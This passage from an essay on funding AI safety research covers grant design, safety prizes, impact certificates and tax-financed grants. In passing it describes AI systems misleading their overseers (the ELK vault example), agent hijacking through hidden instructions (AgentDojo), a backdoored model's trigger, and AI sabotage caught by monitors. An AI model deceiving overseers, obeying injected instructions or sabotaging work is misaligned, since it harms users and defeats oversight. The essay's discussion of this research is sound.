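A two-year project illustrates why. The familiar method has a 50% chance of success each year. A new method has a 30% chance of working. If it works, it succeeds in both years. If it fails in the first year, the researcher goes back to the familiar method in the second. The table gives the expected number of successes she would be paid for.

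| Terms of the grant | Familiar method | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Equal payment for success in either year | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| The same, but the grant ends after a first-year failure | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Payment for second-year success only, with no early end | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Under the usual terms, the researcher does slightly better with the familiar method. The threat of losing the grant makes the new method much less attractive. She explores only when her reward depends on the second year's results and not the first's. Rewarding her later also stops her from taking the money and doing nothing in the first year. Manso's model adds a role for feedback, since a researcher who learns early that an idea is hopeless wastes less time on it.

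*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) tested this theory on American biologists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, paid for specific projects with defined results, typically in cycles of three to five years, and often refused to renew a grant after a failure. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, chose people instead of projects and usually supported them for at least five years. Its first review was lenient and mainly checked that the researcher had taken on new and uncertain projects. Its second review depended much more on results. Researchers who lost HHMI support got two more years of funding to wind down.

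The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but still depended on grants from bodies like the NIH, and gave more weight to those who most resembled the HHMI group. The HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. If they were simply better scientists than the comparison group, they should have had fewer of these failures, so they seem to have taken bigger risks.

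But HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. Its judges looked closely at each candidate's future plans and may have seen promise that does not appear in publication records. HHMI scientists also had generous research budgets, and other researchers may have cited them more because of their status. Nintil, a blog about science policy, says the effect may be too good to be true and doubts that the approach would work beyond a small elite. Azoulay has also said it is unclear how far the model can scale.

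The study supports patience more than prizes. HHMI paid salaries and laboratory costs in advance and rewarded late success with more support. An AI safety funder could copy this by funding a researcher for five years and reviewing her best few papers at the end. The funder would need to be able to recognise a good paper by then, and to accept that AI may change enormously in the meantime. A milestone grant with a target every six months avoids a long commitment to a bad project, but its terms closely resemble those that make the new method least attractive in the example. As a compromise, the funder could count a well-run experiment with a negative result as a milestone.

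### The record of AI safety prizes

The AI Alignment Prize attracted 40 entries in its first round and 37, 12 and 10 in the next three. Its organisers thought it lacked prestige, and it took a lot of their time. Other contests held later were larger.

| Prize | Paid | Entries | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting Latent Knowledge, 2022 | $274,000 | 197 | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | $55,000 | 99 | 11 third prizes |
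| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | $250,000 | Nearly 100 | 8 prizes |

The three contests paid about $579,000 in total. By comparison, the Alignment Project, a grant programme of the British government's AI Security Institute, had £27 million for alignment research when the institute announced the project's first 60 grants.

#### Eliciting Latent Knowledge

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system honestly report what it knows. Karnofsky (2022), in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, illustrates the problem with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system controls the vault's traps, and people want to train it to tell them whether a robber has taken the diamond. They can reward only answers that look right to them, so the system may learn to report what a person watching the video would believe rather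 than what happened, and the two can differ if a robber tampers with the camera.

In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center judged entries by argument because nobody could test a solution on a real system of this kind. The rules asked for a training method that survived every counterexample the centre had published so far. A proposal earned at least $5,000 if the judges needed a new counterexample to defeat it. Some entrants suggested rewarding the system when its answers varied with hidden facts about the vault. The judges replied that the system could vary its answers at random and still tell people only what they would believe. The centre had already listed that counterexample, so the best proposals of this type received only an honourable mention.

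This is a clever way to test research with no measurable output because it gives entrants a clear standard to meet. But it depends on the judges, and a proposal they cannot defeat may still be wrong. The Alignment Research Center said when it reported the results that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", had applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct its mistakes. It warned that failing to win was not a reliable sign of a poor idea. The field's small size also caused a problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on the centre's board.

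The number and quality of the entries surprised the judges. Several entries contained ideas that were new to the judges, but most explored approaches they had already considered. The rules allowed up to $50,000 for a highly promising new idea, but no prize exceeded $20,000. The contest was therefore only a modest success as a way to buy new ideas. The centre also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute, and the value of that is hard to estimate without knowing what the entrants did next.

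Nobody had solved the problem when the contest ended. Mark Xu, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), then put the chance of a complete solution at about one in three. ARC later published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about an open problem that ARC called central to its approach, but did not credit the contest in its announcement.

#### Inverse Scaling

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes a contest with a more measurable target. The organizers asked for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. In one winning task, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a spelling mistake. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones often corrected it despite the instruction.

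The organisers expected entrants to exploit the measure, perhaps without meaning to. A quiz with its right and wrong answers swapped would show the required pattern, because better models would score worse on it. The organisers therefore paid people to check the answers. They also tested each task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case entrants had picked examples that happened to confuse only the public models.

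The organisers offered up to $250,000 but paid only $55,000. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000, and none met the standard for the five second prizes or the $100,000 grand prize. Many tasks showed the pattern clearly without showing that the failure would matter in the real world. Measuring the pattern was easier than judging its importance, and that judgement decided whether most of the money was paid. By keeping to their standard, the organisers avoided paying $100,000 for a curiosity, but their caution meant that entrants who had hoped for the larger prizes did not get them.

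*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports tests of the eleven tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters. It still classes four tasks as showing inverse scaling overall, but on several others the largest models improved again. McKenzie and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did well on some of the tasks. The contest was still useful because it helped researchers discover that such trends can reverse. If the organisers had paid in proportion to how far performance fell on the models then available, they would have paid most for the steepest declines, whether or not those declines lasted.

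#### SafeBench and later contests

SafeBench offered prizes for new safety benchmarks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, the judges considered how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each. One of the $50,000 winners, Cybench, tests whether models can solve 40 professional-level hacking problems. The American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic had all used it by the time it won.

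That is the best evidence of practical use in the record of these prizes, but it is little help in judging what the prize achieved, since the institutes started using Cybench before the award. The Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes* allowed entrants to submit a paper they had already written, as long as they had published it after the contest began. Another top winner, AgentDojo, tests whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the data it reads. Invariant Labs, which built it with ETH Zurich, had released it and presented it at a leading conference before it won. Its makers might well have built it without the prize. The money could still have helped them continue, or encouraged others to build benchmarks later, but a list of winners would not show either effect.

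Companies have also run contests. OpenAI invited people to find safety faults in its open-weight gpt-oss model, and *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* (ndurner) reports more than 600 entries. Amazon held a tournament in which some teams attacked AI coding models and others defended them. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon gave every team $250,000 and computing credits at the start, with further prizes for the winners, so university teams did not have to pay for their own research. Amazon also penalised defenders whose models refused too many harmless requests. This addressed the multitask problem in practice, because Amazon measured both safety and helpfulness.

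Martian, an AI company, offered $1 million for interpretability research, split between grants for promising work and awards for finished work. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model they had backdoored. Anyone who claims to have found the trigger can type it in and show what the model does, so the judge needs little expertise.

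### Would much larger prizes work?

In 2026, as donors prepared for the new AI fortunes, some writers argued for billions of dollars in pull funding. A foundation can hire only so many people who can assess research proposals, but it can promise money for a result without knowing who will produce it. Investors could pay for teams in return for a share of the prize, which would help researchers who cannot afford to wait for it. People with no history in AI safety could compete on equal terms. Their motives would matter less than in Aldashev and colleagues' model, because an unmotivated team would get nothing until it succeeded.

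Advocates accept that choosing targets would be difficult. One proposal starts with a contest for ideas about what to reward. Experts would then estimate the value of each result, and economists, lawyers and forecasters would work out the terms. The planning might cost a few million dollars, which is little compared with the cost of a badly written billion-dollar prize.

#### Paying for a forecast reduction in risk

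An example target in the same proposal is a cheap security measure that lowers the risk of someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Independent forecasters with good records would judge how much the risk had fallen. This is attractive because the funder would pay for the result they want, lower risk, without having to say in advance how to achieve it.

Suppose the funder pays $50 million for each percentage point of reduced risk, and the forecasters think a device lowers the chance of a theft over five years from 20% to 18%. The inventor receives $100 million. If each estimate is wrong by one point, in opposite directions, the right payment could be nothing or $200 million. Asking more forecasters would cancel out some of their individual errors but not the errors they share, such as a common misunderstanding of how spies work.

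No one can check the estimates afterwards either, because a prevented theft, like a prevented accident, cannot be observed. The forecasters would mostly be judging how persuasive the inventor's case was, and the inventor could spend a good part of $100 million on strengthening its appeal.

It would be better for the funder to hire skilled hackers to attack systems with and without the device, then pay according to how much longer the protected systems held out. If testing every entry this way were too expensive, forecasters could predict the results for all of them, and the funder could test a random few and reward the most accurate forecasters. Hackers hired for a month are less dangerous than a government intelligence service with several years, so the test would measure resistance to ordinary attackers better than resistance to the most dangerous ones.

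#### Which problems have a target

Delaney sorts safety problems by how well a funder could specify a solution. The targets in this table follow that essay.

| Problem | A possible target | What could go wrong after payment |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how others use their AI chips | A device that lets a data centre run models but not train them, at a set cost and quality | Someone finds a way round the device |
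| AI control (containing a system that may be hostile) | A weak model that catches a stronger one's deliberate sabotage, within a computing budget | Real sabotage looks different from the sabotage in the test |
| Interpretability | The hidden trigger in a particular model | The method does not work on other models |
| Alignment | A varied panel of researchers agrees that someone has solved the problem | The panel shares a mistake |

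Delaney thinks chip verification is the most promising area and suggests an advance commitment to buy a certain number of devices. That seems right, because engineers can say in detail what such a device should do, and an independent team can try to break it before the funder pays. Control comes next, since a test can specify how much sabotage a monitor must catch, though the test would also need to limit false alarms. Interpretability changes direction so quickly that a prize for a particular method could be irrelevant within a year. Delaney is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment, and considers policy work a poor fit because judging it is so subjective.

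Progress in AI makes it harder to set the prize amount, even when the target is clear. As with FrontierMath, better models could soon make a hard target easy, and a prize that seemed barely sufficient would become far too large. AI companies with the strongest private models would be well placed to win it. A funder could start with a low prize and raise it every few months until somebody claims it. Teams might wait for a larger prize, but each would risk losing to a rival.

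#### Effects on the choice of topics

Large prizes for checkable problems would draw people to those problems. Some of this shift would be welcome, since chip verification could make an international agreement on AI possible, and few people have the skills to build it. But Delaney warns that researchers might leave more important work to compete. If they did, they would tend to leave work that no test covers.

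The multitask example can describe the whole field if its ten units of effort represent the field's researchers. With a bonus of 1 for measured topics, 8.6 units go to those topics and 1.4 to the rest, and the value of the research falls from 5 to 3.5. New researchers would make up some of the loss, but total effort would have to grow by over 60%, to about 16.2 units, for the value to return to 5. About 14.5 of those units would go to measured topics.

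The example assumes that measured and unmeasured research are equally important and that each needs the other. A field with plenty of theorists and hardly any hardware engineers could gain from the same bonus. The effect also depends on who responds. If the prize for a chip device attracts engineers from the semiconductor industry, theorists will continue their current work, and safety research will gain people it could not otherwise have hired. A prize for better scores on an alignment benchmark would more likely attract people who already work on alignment, since they have the right skills, and leave them less time for questions the benchmark doesn't cover.

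## Retroactive funding and impact certificates

Retroactive funders pay for finished work according to a later judgement of its value, so they can reward results they never thought to ask for. A prize with a preset target is of little use for such results because the funder must describe them in advance. If a theorist discovers an unexpected flaw in a popular training method, for example, a retroactive funder can pay for the discovery once other researchers have confirmed it.

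The theorist still needs an income in the meantime. An impact certificate is a tradable claim on any retroactive payment a project later receives. The theorist can sell part of it to investors at the start and live on the proceeds, and the investors receive their share of any later payment.

### The case for judging afterwards

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, and Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, were early advocates of paying for results. In *Paying for effort vs. Paying for results* (2015), they argue that this lets donors leave decisions about how to use resources to the people doing the work, whereas donors who cover a project's expenses end up making those decisions themselves. In *Projections vs. Evaluations* (2015), they add that judging finished work takes fewer resources than predicting success, requires less supervision, and rewards performance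 rather than skill at fundraising.

Retroactive funding makes some kinds of research much easier to judge, but helps less with others. Before an interpretability project starts, a reviewer has to guess whether the team will find anything. Two years later, the reviewer can repeat the experiment and see whether other teams have built on it. Waiting two years helps much less when the reviewer is judging an argument about future AI systems.

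Christiano and Grace tested the idea on a small scale in *$10k of Experimental EA Funding* (2015), which announced ten rounds of $1,000 each for completed projects. Sellers named the lowest price at which they would undo the good their project had done, and an auction combined these prices with the buyers' estimates of value. The blogger Ben Kuhn sold half the impact of his review of the research on donation matching. In *Explaining impact purchases*, he told readers to consider the review only half as much of a good deed as before.

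Impact certificates depend on buyers valuing ownership of a certificate as much as doing the good deed themselves. Otherwise, they have no reason to pay for something that has already happened. The payment could not have caused Kuhn to write his review. It could only encourage future work, by persuading other people that buyers would pay for such work again.

In the first five rounds, Christiano and Grace bought shares in blog posts, translations and outreach. They valued projects partly by estimating how much each had increased donations (*Rounds 1 – 5*, 2015). An AI safety theorist's work would rarely have such a convenient proxy for its value. The rounds also left open how projects would get start-up capital, a problem that investors in certificates are supposed to solve.

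### One certificate from issue to payout

In March 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and the prediction-market company Manifold promised at least $20,000 for finished projects related to forecasting. One project was William Howard's Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to bet on Manifold's markets. Alexander reports in *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results* that Howard kept 25% of the project's impact certificate and sold the other 75% to six investors for $4,000, which valued the whole project at about $5,300.

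Six months later, five judges valued every project, and Alexander offered to buy each certificate at the median valuation. Manifolio's investors would have lost money at that price. But Alexander and Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, particularly liked Manifolio and one other project, and decided to pay more. Manifolio's final price was $9,200, of which the investors received $6,900 and Howard received $2,300. If the tool had been worthless, the investors would have lost their $4,000 and the funders would have paid nothing.

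Chen was a judge and one of the donors, and had also invested in Manifolio. Alexander acknowledged the conflict but allowed it because this was a test and Chen was still mostly giving money to other people. In a larger market, investors would want judges with no stake in the outcome.

The price an investor should pay depends on the judge as much as on the project. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of success and the prize is $100,000. With a perfect judge, a share in the whole prize is worth $20,000. Now suppose the judge recognises only half of successes and rewards a tenth of failures. The share is worth

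$100,000 × (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = $18,000.

The price has fallen by only a tenth, but 44% of the expected payments now go to failures. The reward for succeeding has fallen by 60%. Turning a failure into a success raises the expected payment by $100,000 with the perfect judge but by only $40,000 with the poor one, because the chance of payment rises only from 10% to 50%.

Investors can't correct the judge's errors, because they make money by predicting the verdict, whether or not it is right. An investor who spots a project that will fail but impress the judge has a financial reason to buy it. *Manifund prediction markets but charity*, an account by someone Manifund had offered $500 to invest, describes the investor's role as matching proposals to funders who hold certain values. This matching can be useful, but it doesn't independently check the research.

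A long wait lowers the price as well. If the verdict takes ten years and investors want a return of 15% a year, they will pay only about $4,400 today for the share worth $18,000.

### What the trials found

Manifolio was one of 18 projects in the mini-grants trial. Investors put in $33,220, and the funders paid about $31,000. Three projects made a profit, but only one, a course on rationality and effective altruism at the University of Maryland, would have done so without the two price increases. The teacher expected about ten students and got 60. An investor who had bought the whole certificate for $300 received $7,500, and the teacher was entitled to none of it.

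The judges had trouble valuing the course. Alexander showed that one could justify a valuation of $100,000 by assuming that a few students would later donate a tenth of their income or do important work. Most judges chose between $5,000 and $10,000. Attendance was easy to check, like the trainee counts that AI safety programmes report, but the value of the course depended on what the students did later.

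The investors' choices disappointed Alexander. The best-funded project received $8,000 to subsidise betting markets, and the judges couldn't see what it added to the many markets that already existed. This is weak evidence against investors in general, since a relative of the project's founder supplied about $7,400 of the money. A more worrying case is the Base Rate Times, a website that presents forecasts in the style of a newspaper. Its founder valued it at $20,000, and nobody invested. He built it anyway with his own money, and the judges thought it was worth $6,000. An ordinary grant could have covered his costs.

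Judges also disagreed widely about Devansh Mehta's attempt to create a certificate market for investigative journalism in India. One recommended $50,000, but the median was $1,000. The project was unfinished, so the judges had to predict its future, which retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary. Alexander offered to let Mehta and his main investor keep the certificate and sell it later for up to $10,000. Judges of much AI safety theory would also have to make such predictions after six months, and perhaps after six years.

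Manifund, which grew out of this trial, ran the next two. For the Manifold Community Fund, judges made offers for certificates every month instead of once at the end. According to Manifund (2024), the judges' comments helped the founders, but nobody accepted an offer before the last round, because each offer covered only the work done so far. Judging was slow and dull, and fewer of Manifold's staff took part each month. The best projects had received no money from investors, so Manifund concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well. Alexander's *Impact Markets* had already listed a prize without investors or certificates as an option that funders could use immediately.

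The 2024 round was more ambitious. Alexander's grant programme, ACX Grants, gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects and let rejected applicants sell certificates. Five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider buying certificates for successful projects a year later. Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects.

| Trial | Projects | Investors put in | Funders paid | Organisers' verdict |
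|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACX mini-grants, 2023 | 18 | $33,220 | About $31,000 | 4 out of 10 from Alexander, 7 out of 10 from Manifund |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | 12 | Not reported | $16,000 | A simple prize would have worked as well |
| ACX Grants impact market, 2024 | 12 | About $50,000 | No published figure found | Went "okay", with less investment than hoped |

About a third of the money in the 2024 round came from one donor, who gave 24 volunteers $500 each to invest and gave one of them another $5,000. The volunteers wrote thoughtful comments and mostly enjoyed themselves, but some strongly disliked being asked to seek a profit. They were investing the donor's money, and all investors in this round had to give any winnings to charity, so we can learn little from the trial about how people would invest when their own money was at risk.

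In May 2024 Manifund said it had not yet found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. It has since given up on proving the idea through small tests, because good investors are scarce and the arrangements are too complicated for the sums involved. Nobody signed up when Chen offered a session on the future of impact markets at a 2026 conference where Christiano and Alexander were among the speakers.

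Manifund still thinks such markets could coordinate philanthropy on a large scale. It now suggests that founders of charitable projects set up ordinary companies, so that small funders can buy shares and large funders can later award the companies prizes. Shares are more familiar than impact certificates, and the law governing them is settled. But a company can pay its profits to its owners, so donors would lose the protection Hansmann described.

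### How much of this was AI safety work

Very little of the certificate money went to AI safety. In 2023 Manifund sent $2.06 million to projects, $45,000 of it through certificates, mostly for small forecasting projects. Technical AI safety received $1.57 million that year, almost all in ordinary grants.

Manifund tried to attach impact certificates to an AI risk essay contest for which Coefficient Giving offered $225,000. Five essayists agreed, but none of them won, and Manifund rated the attempt 2 out of 10. Investors had little to contribute because the essays were already written.

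In the 2024 round, the first year of AI Safety Tokyo reached its minimum funding, according to Manifold's *Which ACX Grants 2024 impact certs will meet their minimum funding*. So did a plan to distribute copies of a Harry Potter fan novel in Bangalore, which Manifund's staff hoped would interest readers in alignment, and a plan to chip wood with a hybrid car. These trials tested whether the certificate mechanism works, but not whether judges can put a fair price on alignment research.

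### What repeated rounds taught Optimism

Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has paid retroactively on a much larger scale. *Certificate of impact* summarises the proposal by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin and others behind this kind of scheme. In the proposal, a body called the Results Oracle judges finished projects, then either pays their makers or guarantees a minimum price for a token linked to the project.

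Optimism's first round, in 2021, paid $1 million to 58 projects. Its third, which ended in early 2024, divided 30 million of the network's own tokens among about 500 projects. Volunteers with voting rights had to compare hundreds of applications, far more than anyone could examine carefully, and famous projects had an advantage. Optimism then limited each round to one kind of work. In the fourth round, voters chose how to weight measures such as user and transaction counts instead of scoring each project.

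Repetition made the rewards easier to predict, but it also led the judges to rely on proxies again. Proxies may be acceptable for software on a network that records every transaction, although people can generate transactions to raise their score. AI safety theory leaves no comparable record. Optimism also benefits when useful projects attract people to its network, so it has a commercial reason to keep its promises.

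### Projects that might do harm

Investors in certificates share in a project's success but do not pay for any damage it does. The forum essay *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* argues that investors will therefore fund risky projects that are clearly likely to do more harm than good.

Suppose a team wants to publish a tool that finds weaknesses in AI systems' defences. There is a 50% chance that developers use it to fix the weaknesses, a benefit worth $1 million, and a 50% chance that criminals use it first, which does $3 million of harm. On average, the project does $1 million of net harm. But if a funder pays $1 million for the good outcome and nothing for the bad one, the project's impact certificate is worth $500,000 on average, so investors will be willing to cover costs of $100,000.

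Grant recipients do not pay for harm either, but a funder can weigh the danger before making a grant, whereas in a certificate market anyone who expects a profit can start the project. Investors in ordinary companies also risk only what they put in, and most societies accept this because it encourages useful ventures. Companies can face lawsuits and regulators, though, and few of their mistakes could be as serious as an AI catastrophe.

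One remedy is to judge a project partly by what people could have expected at the start. A comment on *Being an individual alignment grantmaker* calls a version of this "attributed impact". A funder using it would pay nothing for the tool, even if developers happened to get to it first. But the funder has to judge the original risk after seeing that everything went well, which makes the risk easy to underestimate.

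Suppose a funder makes that mistake 10% of the time. With one funder, the certificate is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $50,000, and investors stay away. With five funders who err independently, the chance that at least one will pay is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The certificate is then worth about $205,000, and the project goes ahead. Real funders share many opinions, so the increase would probably be smaller. Still, having several buyers weakens this remedy, even though it protects investors from the whims of any one judge.

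Investors could instead put down a deposit that they would lose if the project did harm. In the example, the deposit would have to be at least $800,000, eight times the cost of the project, to remove the expected profit. Few supporters of a small research group could afford that. Someone would also have to show that the tool caused the harm, and criminals are unlikely to admit that it did.

Market organisers could also refuse to list dangerous projects. This is probably the most practical remedy, though a rejected founder might sell a certificate elsewhere, and careful screening uses up the expert time that certificates are supposed to save. The objection is therefore strongest for work such as publishing methods of attack. It is much weaker for a project that checks whether an existing benchmark measures what it claims to, and a funder could limit its promise to work of that kind. The forum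 essay applies its argument to the markets themselves, and recommends that donors fund their creation only in advance.

### Whether the funder will pay

A retroactive funder promises to pay in order to get work done, so it has less reason to keep the promise once it has the work. If investors think there is a 70% chance that it will pay as promised, the $18,000 share in the earlier example is worth $12,600. If the verdict is ten years away, they also have to consider whether the funder will still exist. The FTX Future Fund was one of the largest funders of AI safety in 2022, but it disappeared that November when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

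Alexander's promise in 2023 was fairly credible because it had a stated minimum and was due in six months, and because he had a public reputation to protect. In *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, he pointed to his record of paying for things he had said he would. He then spent more than the minimum, which should make a similar promise from him more believable.

The promises in the 2024 round were vaguer. Manifund's announcement (2024) says the funders had "expressed interest" in paying for successful projects, using the criteria they apply to ordinary grants. If a fund would have given $20,000 to a conference with a 50% chance of going well, it should pay $40,000 for the certificate if the conference does go well. This costs the fund the same on average, since it pays nothing when the conference fails.

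The rule is unclear when the fund would have refused the grant. A commenter on the announcement imagined a project that costs $10 and that the funder thinks has a 1% chance of producing $100 worth of good. The funder would turn it down, so if an investor backs it and it succeeds, there is no grant to scale up. Someone suggested in reply that the funder pay the full $100, but left the decision to each funder. Cases like this were bound to arise, because every project in the market had already failed to get a grant from Alexander's programme. Another commenter observed that the funders were on the "honor system".

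The funders were due to buy certificates in 2025, but neither they nor Manifund appear to have published any results. They may have bought some without announcing it, or found nothing worth buying. They also had good reasons to spend the money on new work instead. Alexander reports in *ACX Grants Results 2025* that his programme funded 42 of 654 applications that year and turned down some good ideas for lack of money.

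A funder could make its promise more credible by putting the money in a trust. That would protect investors if the funder went bankrupt, but not if it decided that every project was worthless and took the money back. To prevent this, the funder could commit to paying out the whole sum and let judges decide only how to divide it. It would then gain nothing by undervaluing good research. But it would have to pay out even in a year when nobody produced anything useful, and the commitment would not improve how the money was spent if the judges could not recognise good research.

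## Tax-financed support

Unlike donors, a government can reduce what people earn in the jobs that compete with nonprofit work. Aldashev and colleagues show that a tax on business, paid out as grants to nonprofits, can move a sector from the low-performance equilibrium to the high-performance one, even if the government does not know which managers are motivated. This works only if the tax is large enough and enough new organisations share the money.

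### How a tax changes who runs nonprofits

Suppose the government takes a share *t* of all business income and divides the revenue equally among nonprofits, with no conditions. A business owner keeps (1 − *t*)*y* and donates a share *δ* of that. Each nonprofit then receives

[*δ*(1 − *t*) + *t*] × *y*(1 − *N*) ÷ *N*.

An unmotivated person is indifferent between the two jobs when this budget equals (1 − *t*)*y*. Solving for *N* shows that the budget at that point is

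*A*(1 − *t*)^*α* × (1 + *δ*(1 − *t*))^(1 − *α*).

As in the version without taxes, motivated people run the nonprofits if this number is below 1. In the example where *A* is 1, *α* and *γ* are 0.5, and owners give away 10%, the number is 1.049 without a tax, so unmotivated people run every nonprofit. It falls below 1 once the tax passes about 8.4%.

| Tax on business | Who runs the nonprofits | Share of population running them | Budget of each | Total output |
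|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unmotivated people | 9% | 1.05 | 0 |
| 5% | Unmotivated people | 13% | 1.02 | 0 |
| 10% | Motivated people | 18% | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| 20% | Motivated people | 27% | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 40% | Motivated people | 48% | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 60% | Both, 81% of them motivated | 62% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A 5% tax makes things worse. It raises total funding by 42%, but the money only attracts more unmotivated people, and output stays at zero. A 10% tax lowers business earnings so much that motivated people prefer to run nonprofits. Total funding is 81% higher than without the tax, but there are 93% more nonprofits, so each has about 6% less to spend, and unmotivated people can do better than that in business.

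The tax on business drives out unmotivated managers, but the grants have the opposite effect. If the government spent the revenue on roads instead, a tax of 4.7% would be enough to bring in motivated managers. Once motivated managers are in place, the grants are still worth paying. At a tax of 10%, nonprofits produce 0.17 with the grants and 0.09 without them.

A richer economy needs a higher tax to leave motivated people in sole charge of nonprofits. If *A* is 1.2, the rate has to pass 35%, and if *A* is above about 1.34, no rate achieves this. At tax rates above 47%, every motivated person already runs a nonprofit and some unmotivated people join them. The tax also reduces business output, because people who found nonprofits stop running businesses. Output is 5% lower at a tax of 10%, and 24% lower at 40%.

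Aldashev and colleagues assume a tax on business income only, so an unmotivated manager pays no tax on what she takes. An ordinary income tax would also apply to her salary. In the example, that would cut the required rate to about 3%, because the tax would take part of her reward and nothing from a motivated manager who draws no pay. But prestige and the pleasure of solving puzzles can't be taxed. If those are what attract unmotivated people to AI safety, 8.4% is the better estimate of the required rate.

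### Many small grants or a few large ones

The tax works only if new organisations can also receive the grants. Suppose the government taxes business at 10% but limits the grants to the number of nonprofits that existed before, 9% of the population. Each nonprofit's budget rises from 1.05 to 1.99, while a business owner keeps 0.94 after tax. An unmotivated person now values running a nonprofit at 1.99 and a motivated person values it at 1.41. Both therefore want the job, but the unmotivated person gains more, and only careful selection could keep unmotivated people out.

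Aldashev and colleagues recommend start-up grants for new nonprofits, even at the expense of larger existing ones. They apply the same advice to proposals to give charities part of the proceeds when governments sell public assets. Their reason is that the money would attract people who care about the mission if it were spread over many small organisations, but could attract people who don't if it were concentrated on a few.

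The advice depends on the assumption that the first dollar a nonprofit spends achieves the most. An interpretability team may need three researchers and a lot of computing power to do anything, so a grant that pays for half of one researcher might achieve nothing. The model also has a plentiful supply of equally skilled founders, but in AI safety, the researchers in the hundredth new group may be far less able than those in the tenth.

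Small grants also take more of reviewers' time. A fund of £27 million could make 27 grants of £1 million or 540 grants of £50,000. If three reviewers spend two days each on every successful proposal, the large grants take 162 days of expert time and the small ones take 3,240, not counting time spent on unsuccessful proposals. That would be a heavy burden for a funder that relies on expert judgement because it can't verify results. Small grants therefore suit a funder that has little hope of telling applicants apart, but one with good judges would do better to make larger grants.

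### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds independent research around the world. Business Today reported in February 2026 that most of its grants would be between £50,000 and £1 million. Some researchers also get computing power and expert guidance. If the first 60 grants used the full £27 million, they averaged £450,000.

OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, a little over a fifth of the total. It said its money would fund more of the projects the institute had already vetted, without changing how the institute chose them. The money was announced only in February, so it is too early to tell how well the institute chose.

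The project covers economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and computational complexity (the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve). This range helps with verification because researchers in cryptography and complexity often produce proofs, which other mathematicians can check without trusting the author. Someone still has to judge whether a theorem matters for the safety of real AI systems.

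The range also reduces the risk that public money replaces money companies would have spent anyway. OpenAI said outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap".

The Alignment Project is funded by tax, but its budget of about 40 pence per person in Britain is far too small to change what anyone earns at an AI company, so it does not work like the tax in the model. In the model, such a small grant programme resembles foreign aid, which raises nonprofit budgets without changing the outside option. Like a private foundation, the Alignment Project relies on the skill of its selectors to screen out unmotivated applicants.

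Another advantage of public money is that a fall in AI share prices would hurt a government's budget much less than the budgets of many private donors, because a government taxes the whole economy. A change of minister might hurt it more, however.

### Whether public grants replace private donations

Public grants add less than their face value if they cause private donations to fall, an effect economists call crowding out. The model includes a mild form of this because owners donate a fixed share of what they keep after tax. At a 10% tax, donations fall by 15 cents for each dollar of public grants. In *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, Andreoni and Payne (2011) estimate that the fall is about 75 cents for American charities.

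Andreoni and Payne used the tax returns of 8,062 social service charities, including food banks and housing groups, from 1985 to 2002. Comparing grants with donations directly would be misleading, because an event such as a hurricane can increase both. In that comparison, donations rose by 2.5 cents for each extra dollar of grants. To find changes in grants that were unrelated to a charity's popularity or to local need, they used the seniority of each state's members of the House of Representatives, who may influence where federal money goes. With this method, each extra dollar of grants reduced donations by 76 cents.

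Andreoni and Payne then tried to find out why donations fell. Donors may feel they have already given through their taxes, or charities that receive a grant may stop asking for donations. They found that a $1,000 grant led a charity to spend $141 less on fundraising. They estimated the return on fundraising separately, using changes in charities' debts and building costs, which push them to raise more money. Each dollar of fundraising brought in $5.64, so the cut cost the charity about $800 in donations, slightly more than the whole fall. Donors did not seem to give less in response to the grant itself. After the fall in donations and the saving on fundraising, the charity had about $380 more to spend.

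Charities give up fundraising even though it returns five dollars for every one they spend, because their managers have little reason to continue once a grant has met the year's needs. Managers may dislike fundraising and cannot keep the surplus, and donors often regard high fundraising costs as a sign of a bad charity.

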